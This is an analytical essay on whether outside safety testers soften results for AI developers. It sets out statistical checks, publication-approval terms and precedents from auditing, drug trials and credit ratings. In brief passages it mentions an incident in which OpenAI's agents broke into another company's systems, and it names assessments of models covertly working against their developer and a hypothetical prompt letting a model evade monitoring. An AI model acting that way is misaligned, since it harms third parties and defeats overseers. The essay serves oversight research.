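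Results can favour the developer on tests of both useful and dangerous abilities even when the tester has not softened them. For example, a developer might give outside testers its best harness for mathematics but no help with hacking. An honest tester would then report a high mathematics score and a low hacking score, both of which make the developer look good. The investigator should therefore record what help the developer gave for each test.

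### Adjusting for recorded effort

If effort is on record, the investigator can estimate how the gap grows with the later tester's advantage. A regression fits the line

gap = intercept + slope × difference in effort

The intercept is the expected gap when both testers made the same effort. If unequal effort explains the whole gap, the intercept should be zero. A positive intercept is the part that effort does not explain, and softening is one possible cause. The line can include testing days and token budgets as separate terms. A sensible budget term is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, which is zero when they are equal and rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the ratio.

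In the invented data, the 30 pairs from responsive benchmarks fall into three groups. The grouping excludes the ten controls because extra effort does not affect them.

| Extra testing time on record (weeks) | Pairs | Flattering pairs | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 9.1 |

The averages fall exactly on the line gap = 3.5 + 0.7 × extra weeks, though real data would not fit so neatly. Thirty pairs are too few to conclude that testers softened their results by 3.5 points if individual pairs vary around the line with a standard deviation of 10 points, because the 95% confidence interval for the intercept is then about −5 to +12.

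The invented testers were all candid, so the gap comes entirely from unequal testing time. Each actual extra week of testing adds 1.4 points, and the actual difference averages five weeks, which accounts for the whole average gap of 7 points. The intercept of 3.5 comes entirely from errors in the records, so a larger sample would not fix the estimate.

Published dates may not reflect days when a tester waited for a new checkpoint, or weeks of work before the official start. Suppose such random errors make up half the variation in the recorded differences. When a pair's recorded difference is unusually small, the true difference is then often larger. Pairs recorded at two weeks really differ by 3.5 weeks on average, and those recorded at eight weeks by 6.5. Pairs recorded at zero would really differ by 2.5 weeks on average, which at 1.4 points a week produces the false intercept of 3.5 points.

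Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019) give the general rule in *Reflection on modern methods*. Random error in the measured cause makes the line flatter:

measured slope = ρ × true slope

where ρ is the share of the variation in the records that is real. The fitted line still passes through the average of the data, so if it is flatter it must start higher. It follows that

false intercept = (1 − ρ) × true slope × average difference in effort

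Here this is 0.5 × 1.4 × 5 = 3.5 points. Since later testers usually make more effort, random errors in the records tend to make honest testers look guilty.

Psychologists have had the same problem with claims of unconscious perception. They show people images that are very hard to see, measure how aware each person is of them, and estimate the response at zero awareness. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes simulations in which errors in the awareness score push this estimate above zero even when the true response is zero.

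Keeping only the people who appear unaware does not solve the problem. In one of Shanks's simulations, people could not respond to an image without some awareness of it, yet those the test classed as unaware still showed an average effect of 10.9 milliseconds. An investigator who keeps only pairs with apparently equal effort would make the same mistake. Shanks recommends using one measure to select cases and an independent one to check them. For AI tests, the two measures could be published dates and billing records.

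*Predictions from masked motion with and without obstacles*, a psychological study that used the intercept method, answered this criticism by arguing that it applies only if the effect increases with awareness. In that study, the slope of the effect against awareness was not significant and, if anything, was negative. By the same logic, a lean in the developer's favour that does not grow with the later tester's extra effort would be harder to attribute to effort. But random error in the records of effort also flattens the slope, so a flat slope could mean that the records are nearly worthless.

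Collecting more data doesn't help either if the records stay as poor. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulates hot weather that increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the link between them. Adjusting instead for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt leaves a false link in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each.

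Westfall and Yarkoni found that larger samples make such false findings more likely, because the leftover association becomes easier to detect. With the invented error rate, an investigator with about 260 responsive pairs would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant intercept even though nobody had softened anything.

The remedy is to measure effort twice for some of the pairs and estimate ρ from how closely the two measurements agree. If ρ is 0.5, the investigator doubles the slope to 1.4, and the intercept falls to zero. But according to Morgan and colleagues, estimating a correction factor of two to within 20% requires repeated measurements on 216 cases, more than five times the whole invented data set.

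The correction also assumes that the errors are random. It would not help if testers consistently understated their effort, or if later testers were more skilful. Even the date of an academic test is often a guess, since only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor examined in full text gave a date.

### Comparing changes over time

*Difference in differences* compares two changes instead of two results. Suppose a tester with privileged access examines a model just before release and again six months later, and measures a rise in its success rate on a hacking test from 30% to 45%. A tester with an ordinary account examines the same model in release week and again six months later, and measures a rise from 25% to 37%. Both testers probably benefited from better tools and more time. The privileged tester's result rose by 15 points and the other's by 12, so the estimate is that the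 privileged tester softened its first result by 3 points.

If better tools and more time were the only causes and helped both testers equally, the extra rise would be zero. The calculation also cancels out any constant difference between the testers, such as a weaker harness that always lowers one tester's score by five points.

However, the assumption of equal improvement is doubtful. The privileged tester may have started with three days and a strict rate limit, and so had more to gain from extra time. If its honest improvement should have been one and a half times the other tester's, its expected gain would be 18 points, and the estimate of softening would be −3 instead of +3. The assumption can also fail near the top of the scale, since a tester who starts at 90% cannot gain 15 points.

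Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that violated assumptions can greatly distort the results of methods like this one, and suggest that a less exact answer based on weaker assumptions is sometimes preferable. In this example, publishing the range from −3 to +3 would be more honest than publishing the single figure of 3.

The design also misses softening that continues after release. The privileged tester still wants access to the developer's next model, so it may soften the later result as well. If it softens both results by the same amount, the effects cancel out.

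An investigator could instead track testers' results from before they first received privileged access. Núñez and Matthews describe a similar check in covid-19 vaccine research. Some studies compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people during the first two weeks after the injection, when the vaccine could not yet have worked, so any difference in infections had to come from something else. If a tester's results were already more favourable to developers than other outsiders' results before it had privileged access, access is probably not the cause, although the tester may have hoped to receive it.

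But access may also replace months of work with an eight-day window, and developers may choose testers they expect to be friendly. Assigning testers to models at random, as researchers have done with auditors in another field, would prevent developers from choosing friendly testers but would not give testers more time.

### Checking a report against its own numbers

An investigator can look for softened wording without running a second test, because a report's conclusion should match what the tester saw, even if the tester had only three days and saw few successful attacks. One group of coders receives the results and a description of the test, without the tester's conclusion. Another group receives only the conclusion, with the numbers removed. Both groups rate how dangerous the model seems on the 0 to 3 scale introduced earlier.

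Suppose a report says that a model took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts and concludes that it "shows limited offensive ability". If coders who saw the results rate the model 2 and those who saw the conclusion rate it 1, the conclusion is milder than the evidence. Unequal effort should not cause this gap, because it affects the evidence and the conclusion together. If conclusions are regularly milder than the results in the same reports, softening becomes more plausible.

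The closest large precedent is a study of academic papers by Gringras and Salahshoor, who estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although the papers had tested particular models. Abstracts also tended to omit important conditions. Only 2.2% of those on reasoning models said whether reasoning was on, about a tenth of the share among full texts. Gringras and Salahshoor do not accuse anyone of bad faith, and most of the researchers whose papers they studied presumably had no private access to protect. Summaries can therefore lose important qualifications without any pressure from a developer.

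For this reason, the investigator needs a baseline for each tester. METR's report on Kimi K2 Thinking could contribute to one, because the model is freely downloadable and its developer cannot revoke METR's access. If METR's conclusions were milder than its numbers supported only when it depended on a developer for access, that would be stronger evidence of bias towards developers than if they were always milder. However, one report is too few for a reliable baseline, and a less capable model may call for milder language anyway.

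A mild conclusion can also be correct. Three takeovers in ten attempts mean less if the simulated network had no defenders, so the coders need to know the test conditions and enough about hacking to judge them. The check also misses any softening that happened before the numbers reached the report, such as counting doubtful successes as failures. But it requires no access to the model and no computing power.

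## Results that never enter the comparison

All these checks start from published results. If a tester withholds an alarming early result, or a later tester never writes up a dull one, the investigator has no pair of results to compare. The remaining pairs can then show errors that mostly favour developers, even if every published report is fair.

### How missing pairs create a lean

Suppose many equally capable models each take the same hacking test before and after release. The testers are honest and equally skilled, so a model's two scores differ only by luck. In half the pairs, the pre-release score is the lower one, which favours the developer. Now suppose the highest-scoring quarter of pre-release results is never published. Those scores were high only by luck, so the later scores for the same models would usually be lower. Among the remaining pairs, 62.5% favour the developer.

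In general, if the worst share w of the early results is missing,

share of flattering pairs = (1 + w) / 2

The formula follows from ranking the possible results from 0 (best for the developer) to 1 (worst). A later result looks worse than an early result of rank r with probability 1 − r. The early results that remain have ranks from 0 to 1 − w, so their average rank is (1 − w) / 2. Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

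Selective retesting has the same effect. A later tester with money for only a few models may choose the ones whose early results look suspiciously good. If later testers examine only the half of the models with the lowest early hacking scores, w is 0.5 and 75% of the pairs favour the developer, even though nobody has hidden or softened any results.

Real models differ in ability, which weakens the effect. A high early score may come from a model that really is good at hacking, in which case the later score will probably be high too. Withholding can even remove a pair whose early score favoured the developer, if the later tester would have found the model even more dangerous.

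Later testers also decide what to publish after seeing their results. A test that confirms the earlier score makes a dull paper, while a new danger may bring attention or funding. Suppose later testers published every result that looked worse for the developer than the early one, but only 43% of the others. If 56 pairs were evenly split between flattering and unflattering early results, all 28 flattering pairs would be published but only 12 of the unflattering ones, the same split as in the invented data set of 40 pairs.

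### How many missing pairs would matter

The investigator can check how fragile the sign test's result for those 40 pairs is by adding imaginary unflattering pairs and recalculating the one-sided p-value.

| Missing unflattering pairs | Flattering pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 of 40 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 28 of 42 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 28 of 44 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 28 of 45 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 28 of 50 | 0.24 |
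| 16 | 28 of 56 | 0.55 |

Five missing pairs would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05 if all of them were unflattering. Some missing pairs would probably be flattering, which makes the result slightly more robust. If ten pairs were missing, at least seven would have to be unflattering to raise the p-value above 0.05.

The investigator found 12 unflattering pairs, so if there were five more, 29% of all unflattering pairs would be missing. A result from a larger collection is harder to overturn. If 70 of 100 pairs were flattering, about 21 unflattering pairs would have to be missing, or 41% of all unflattering pairs. But if 57% of unflattering pairs regularly go missing, a collection of any size will split about 70 to 30 when the full set is evenly divided.

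These figures assume that missing pairs are the only problem. If the benchmark is 55% instead of 50%, to allow for unequal testing effort, one missing unflattering pair raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06.

### Who approves a tester's report

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before METR could publish it. METR says this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The same condition still applied when METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

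METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not rule on safety conclusions. METR writes in both reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat either evaluation as robust formal oversight.

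Some findings were more exposed to a veto than others. METR could publish anything that relied only on access that had since become public, which should cover most of what goes into a benchmark score once the model is on sale. But its judgment that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk relied partly on private assurances from OpenAI, such as that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have reproduced that part of the report.

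OpenAI describes a broader review than METR does. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), staff review and approve outside testers' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Accuracy leaves more room for argument than confidentiality does. A tester might call a model's behaviour deception where the developer sees a misunderstanding, and each could sincerely believe the other had the facts wrong.

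OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which it describes as illustrative. One requires the tester to get written approval before publishing anything. It treats a model's outputs as confidential if the model is not public on the proposed publication date, and this rule covers individual versions and snapshots. A result from an early checkpoint could therefore stay confidential after customers had received the finished model. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential. A third ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those for trade secrets.

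The removals seem minor in at least one case. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from its GPT-5 report: details of the questions on which it had sought assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

These reassurances all come from reports that passed review. If a developer blocked a report entirely, the tester might be unable to say so, and the public record would contain only the satisfactory cases.

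Developers also select which results they publish. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Another company confirmed that it used outside testers but preferred not to name them, so an investigator would not know whom to ask for missing results.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The participating companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments. But the companies could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without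 disclosure.

Any company could also leave the exercise silently before approving the release of its information. The published report names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR found and left.

### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors contain new rules about publication. The most detailed public terms concern Apollo Research, which is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models covertly work against their developer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main conditions from Apollo's announcement:

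- OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.
- Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

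These terms protect unwelcome findings better than the 2025 contract excerpts, which give no such assurance. Redaction could still be uneven, though, because unfavourable findings often contain more sensitive information than favourable ones. If Apollo found a prompt that let a model evade OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI would have a legitimate security reason to keep the prompt private, whereas a finding that the monitoring worked might contain nothing sensitive.

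Redacting evidence would also hamper the check in which coders compare a report's conclusion with its results, because they cannot tell whether a conclusion is too mild without seeing the evidence for it.

Critics expect OpenAI to use the available limits to its advantage. Zvi reports that three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI said it fired them over inappropriate sharing of information with outside safety researchers. The three may hold a grudge, but their firing may also have made other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

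Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that conversations with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee not on an approved list.

Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor or have the final say on much of what they examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

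Apollo is more hopeful, calling the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Much of the critics' case concerns what the assessors will be able to find, which matters here as much as what they may publish. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. If the agreed scope leaves out the most troubling questions, there will be no unwelcome results to redact, and the tester could follow every publication rule and still report results that favour the developer.

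The other assessors work under different expectations. Zvi writes that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. If Goodfire privately reports a fault and OpenAI fixes it before release, customers get a safer model, but an investigator may never learn about the early result.

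### How to find and prevent missing results

A public register of tests that have been started would show investigators where to look for unpublished results. Before seeing any results, the tester would record the model, the planned tests and the starting date. It would later report whether it had published, abandoned the work or failed to get the developer's approval. The registrar could keep entries sealed until the model's release, since developers do not want competitors to learn their schedules.

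Apollo Research's *Scheming research* already lists models that Apollo has assessed, with dates, the behaviours it looked for and its key findings. A register would also include assessments that never produced a publishable finding. Developers' contracts with testers would have to permit the entries, because a tester who must keep an agreement's terms secret may not be free to disclose that the agreement exists.

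The register would also show the most early results that could be missing. Suppose it listed 44 pre-release tests, one for each of 44 models, and 40 had supplied the pairs in the invented data set. At most four pairs could then be missing for lack of an early result. Even if all four early results would have been unflattering, the p-value would be 0.048, so the lean would still be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

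To prevent selective retesting, later testers could commit to testing every released model on a fixed list and publishing all the results, including unremarkable ones. If they lacked the resources for that, they could choose models at random, which would give them fewer pairs without favouring the suspicious cases. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent checks should continue after deployment because a single check goes out of date as systems change. They also want evaluation to be proportionate to risk, so they would not support testing every product equally.

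A bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require licensed outside assessments of large developers every six months. Regular assessments would leave less room to choose when to test, but they would produce pairs of results to compare only if assessors repeated the same measurements on the same models.

Complete retesting could also help detect withholding. An investigator could compare the later results of models whose early results were published with those of models that had an early test on the register but no published result. If the second group looked much more dangerous, withholding would be one plausible reason. Another is that results for more dangerous models might involve more confidential information and so take longer to get through review.

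Contracts could also let testers report that something is missing without revealing what it was. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* begins with a summary statement that companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions marked in the text. A stricter version would give the number of removals, the reason for each and whether the tester objected. It should appear in every report, even if the developer asked for no changes, so that readers would notice if it were missing. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to publish unfavourable findings as well as favourable ones, and to record what they could not examine and how this limits their conclusions.

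Developers will have to publish summaries of the yearly audits that Illinois requires from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This should make it harder for developers to withhold an entire audit. But they can still leave an unwelcome detail out of a summary, so auditors would need the right to say when that happens.

Stricter terms could reduce the number of voluntary tests. METR allowed companies to withdraw without a public announcement, partly to stay on good terms with them. A company that had to announce its withdrawal might refuse to take part, and METR would then have no findings about that company.

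## What paired comparisons found in other fields

Factories, drug companies and borrowers often pay the people who examine them, and researchers have measured how much this biases the findings in the payer's favour. They had far more results to work with than anyone studying AI testing has, and in one case they could assign the examiners at random.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The closest match to the AI question is pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report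 differently if factories no longer chose and paid them.

Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements under the old system, even though its rules were strict. The average factory reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The rules limited an audit team to 15 factories a year and an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same factory, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate.

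The researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen 233 of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

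The other 240 factories went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of these factories too. The auditors did not know this would happen, and it had no effect on their pay.

Each pair is an auditor's reading and a college's reading of the same pollutant at the same outlet, taken with the same technology and procedures. In the reformed group, the colleges typically took their readings ten days after the auditor. The main comparison has 566 pairs from the usual system and 552 from the reformed one.

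| System | College's reading within the legal limit | Auditor's reading within the legal limit | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 |
| Reformed | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance.

The limit for airborne dust from factory boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just under the limit by default was cheaper than taking a proper sample, even when an accurate reading would have pleased the client more.

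### Ruling out innocent explanations

The colleges did not find the same crowding below the limit. They would have found it if factories had aimed for emissions just under the limit to save money, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most factories could just meet.

Advance notice is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Auditors arranged their visits beforehand, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day, whereas the colleges came without warning. An honest auditor would then record less pollution than the college, which may account for part of the 28.8 points. But auditors in the reformed system also arranged their visits beforehand, and their clients had at least as much reason to clean up for the day, so advance notice can't explain why the gap shrank by 23 points. Comparing the gaps in the two systems is again a difference-in-differences calculation, but here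 random assignment supports the assumption that the two groups were otherwise alike.

Differences between auditors do not explain the change. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at the reformed factories, similar to the 15 points found across all firms. When they also subtracted the colleges' readings, the auditors' average understatement still shrank by about half, but this estimate is less certain (p = 0.12) because fewer factories had those readings.

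Missing reports could also have distorted the result, since about three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year. The two groups submitted at similar rates, however. When the researchers gave extra weight to reports from factories that resembled the missing ones, the estimated reduction in false compliance fell from 23 points to 19. An investigator of AI tests could similarly give extra weight to models that resemble those with no published early result, though with a few dozen models the weights would be very rough.

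The experiment is less helpful on the problem of unequal effort, because the reform gave auditors more money as well as more independence. An auditor with 24,000 rupees for a 40,000-rupee job cannot measure everything. A lack of money could explain missing readings, but not invented ones just below the limit, so at least some of the old gap was real misreporting. Higher fees alone probably would not have stopped it. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, while the extra fee averaged 21,000. Without the surprise visits, most auditors would have made more money by keeping the extra fee and skipping the extra work.

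The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. However, they began at every reformed factory at once, so this evidence does not come from random assignment.

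### Applying the Gujarat design to AI models

The colleges could return within days and use the same instruments, whereas most post-release testers of AI models come later and have better ones. If pollution meters had become twice as sensitive between the two visits, the colleges would have found more pollution than even an honest auditor. The nearest AI equivalent is a rerun with a matched budget within a week or two of the original test. In one way this would be easier than in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day and a saved checkpoint does not change.

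AI tests are unlikely to show a gap as large as the 29 points found in Gujarat. The regulator there gave audit reports little more than a formal review, and a factory could shop around for a lenient auditor. METR and AISI publish their findings to a critical audience, and an invented score would cause a scandal.

But the direction of the result still applies to AI testing, at least as a warning. The same firms reported differently under different incentives, which suggests that an examiner's character is a poor guide to how it will report. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies lessons from other industries to AI audits, concludes that auditors should ideally be neither selected nor paid by the company they audit. Current practice often falls short. The paper notes that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act called auditors "independent" even though the audited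 company would choose and pay them.

Random assignment also needs someone with the power to impose it. The Gujarat regulator could order a factory to accept an auditor it had not chosen. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned tester can refuse the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend measures that would be easier to introduce, such as public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they have audited.

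Long relationships may also be a problem. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. A few AI testers repeatedly test models from the same developers. Yet replacing them for each new model would waste what they have learned, and Duflo and colleagues think longer assignments may be better where an auditor needs time to understand a client.

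An auditor's reputation offers some protection against biased reports, but perhaps not in every case. In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the same researchers found that some Gujarat auditors did good work despite the low general standard. They suspect that these auditors used their reputation to protect selected clients from the regulator. Factories with high-quality auditors did incur fewer costly penalties, and the auditors appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise. An AI tester known for blunt reports could likewise help a developer greatly with one lenient report, and an average over all of that tester's pairs might not reveal it.

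The crowding below the legal limit suggests another check, because softened scores might also gather just below the danger thresholds in AI companies' safety policies. An investigator could look for this without post-release results, but would need many scores on one scale with a published numerical threshold, and AI companies often describe their thresholds in words.

### Drug trials

Drug companies fund many trials of their own products, and researchers have compared these with other trials hundreds of times. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that such studies often treat industry money as if it were a drug and research integrity as if it were the patient's health. Each study compares a group of sponsored trials with a group of other trials, so the trials are not truly paired and may differ in more than who paid for them.

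*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, brought together 75 such papers covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Its main figures are ratios, where 1.27 means that if 50% of other studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored studies would.

| Measure | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
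|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The first two ratios are too close together to show that conclusions favour sponsors more than results do. The third is better evidence of softened wording, because it compares each study's conclusions with its own results. If 90% of other studies had conclusions that matched their results, only about 75% of sponsored ones would. This ratio comes from six papers and doesn't show which way the mismatches went, but it supports checking AI test reports in the same way.

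There is much less evidence about harms. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on harms 1.37 times as often as other studies, but this estimate comes from only four papers and has a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93. This weakens the comparison with AI, because testing a model for hacking ability is more like looking for a drug's side effects than testing whether the drug works.

Careless methods do not explain why sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and non-sponsored studies in how well they assigned patients at random or followed them up. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something the standard quality checks do not cover. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress,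 2017) lists the reviewers' possible explanations, which range from how a sponsor frames the question to "spin" in the conclusions.

Researchers disagree about how much of this should be called bias. A company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, and those drugs should do better more often. But it can also test its drug against a weak alternative, such as too low a dose of a rival drug. An earlier review by Lexchin, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, found that the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were about four times as high in sponsored studies. It named badly chosen comparators and unpublished trials as explanations.

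Trials that compare two active treatments can test the innocent explanation, because a better drug should win whoever pays. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with each other or with other drugs. Among the industry-funded trials, when the maker of the drug under test had paid, the odds that the results favoured that drug were about 20 times as high, and the odds that the conclusions favoured it were about 35 times as high. Both figures are very imprecise, with intervals of roughly 4 to 93 and 7 to 168, but even the lower ends are large. The drugs' real merits seem unlikely to explain this, although each company may still have picked the comparisons it expected to win.

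The design of a trial can also make a favourable result easier to get. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, 2015) analysed 319 trials published in 2011 that compared treatments directly, and found that the sponsored ones almost always favoured the sponsor. Some trials of this kind aim only to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, which is easier than showing that it is better.

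Publishing a trial's protocol does not seem to make results less likely to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 89% of 409 industry-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor. The share was 90% among those with a full public protocol and 84% among those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A public register of AI tests would likewise be limited, since it would expose a missing result but not a developer that had steered testers towards tests its model was likely to pass.

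An AI developer influences outside tests less than a drug company influences its own trials. Of the 95 statin trials that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped with the writing. An AI developer always supplies the model, but outside testers usually analyse the results and write the report. In that respect, sponsored drug trials are closer to the system cards that developers write themselves, so the ratios from drug trials probably overstate how much depending on a developer for access biases an outside tester.

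### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. A company can request and pay for one, and it then usually gives the agency private information. Agencies also rate some companies without being asked, mostly from public information. Among 265 firms in 15 countries that Standard & Poor's rated between 1998 and 2000, the unrequested ratings tended to be lower than the requested ones.

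The gap looks like a reward for paying customers, but unequal information could also produce it. An agency that cannot see a bank's internal accounts may give it a low grade as a precaution. If so, the gap should disappear for banks that publish a lot about themselves, and it did in one set of bank ratings.

Unlike in credit ratings, missing information can make the result more flattering in AI testing, because a danger that a hurried tester misses doesn't count against the model. The party with access gives the more flattering result in both fields, but that party is better informed in credit ratings and may be worse informed in AI testing. Giving every examiner the same information would therefore tend to raise unrequested ratings, while giving early AI testers more time would tend to make their findings more alarming.

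Another innocent explanation is that borrowers choose whether to request a rating. Zhao, Moreira and Wang argue that firms in decline are less likely to request one, so agencies treat the absence of a request as a warning sign. They found that unrequested ratings were lower even after controlling for the firms' basic condition. Gibert (2020), in *Solicited versus unsolicited ratings*, also favours this explanation. Gibert found that the shares of companies with unrequested ratings did worse than those of companies with the same grade that had paid for their rating. If unrequested ratings were unfairly harsh, those shares should have done better.

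Gibert also found the opposite gap for national governments, whose unrequested ratings are higher on average than the requested ones. A simple rule that agencies favour whoever pays them cannot explain both patterns. So an investigator of AI tests should check whether a bias holds for each kind of developer and tester before calling it general.

Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2010) modelled a credit rating agency that can misreport a borrower's quality, can publish ratings nobody requested and cares about its reputation. Such an agency might have reasons both to overrate borrowers who pay it and to underrate those who don't. A gap between paid and unrequested ratings is therefore not enough to tell which of them is wrong. The same is true of a gap between pre-release and post-release AI tests, since the post-release tester may be the one who exaggerates.

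A stronger comparison uses two ratings of the same company. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rates with ratings from one paid by investors. The ratings differed more for companies from which the first agency plausibly had more business to gain or lose. A constant difference in the agencies' methods could not explain this variation.

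An investigator could look for the same pattern in AI tests. If access makes testers more lenient, a tester that relies on one developer for most of its private access should favour that developer more than a tester that works with five would. However, the first tester may also know that developer's models unusually well, just as a rating agency may see more private information from its biggest clients.

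Credit ratings can also be checked against whether borrowers eventually repay, a check that AI testing mostly lacks. Duflo and colleagues describe a study of ratings for complex bundles of debt, in which Griffin and Tang found that the team monitoring existing ratings at one agency was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. The size of the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. An investigator could compare early AI reports with the incidents that follow a model's release, but serious incidents are rare, and a dangerous model may be available for years before anyone tries to misuse it.

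## What the available pairs on AI models show

The best evidence would be a study of many models that compared early results from testers who depended on the developer with later results from testers who did not. None of the work below does this. METR measured several models twice while improving its own test, OpenAI compared its forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release, and Epoch AI tested a model for which OpenAI had already announced a score. All three provide early and late results on the same model, but no pair meets all the matching rules.

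### METR's repeated measurements

To estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, METR has it attempt each task several times and fits a curve, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a first estimate of 162 minutes for h and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8 and a success rate of about 29% on an eight-hour task.

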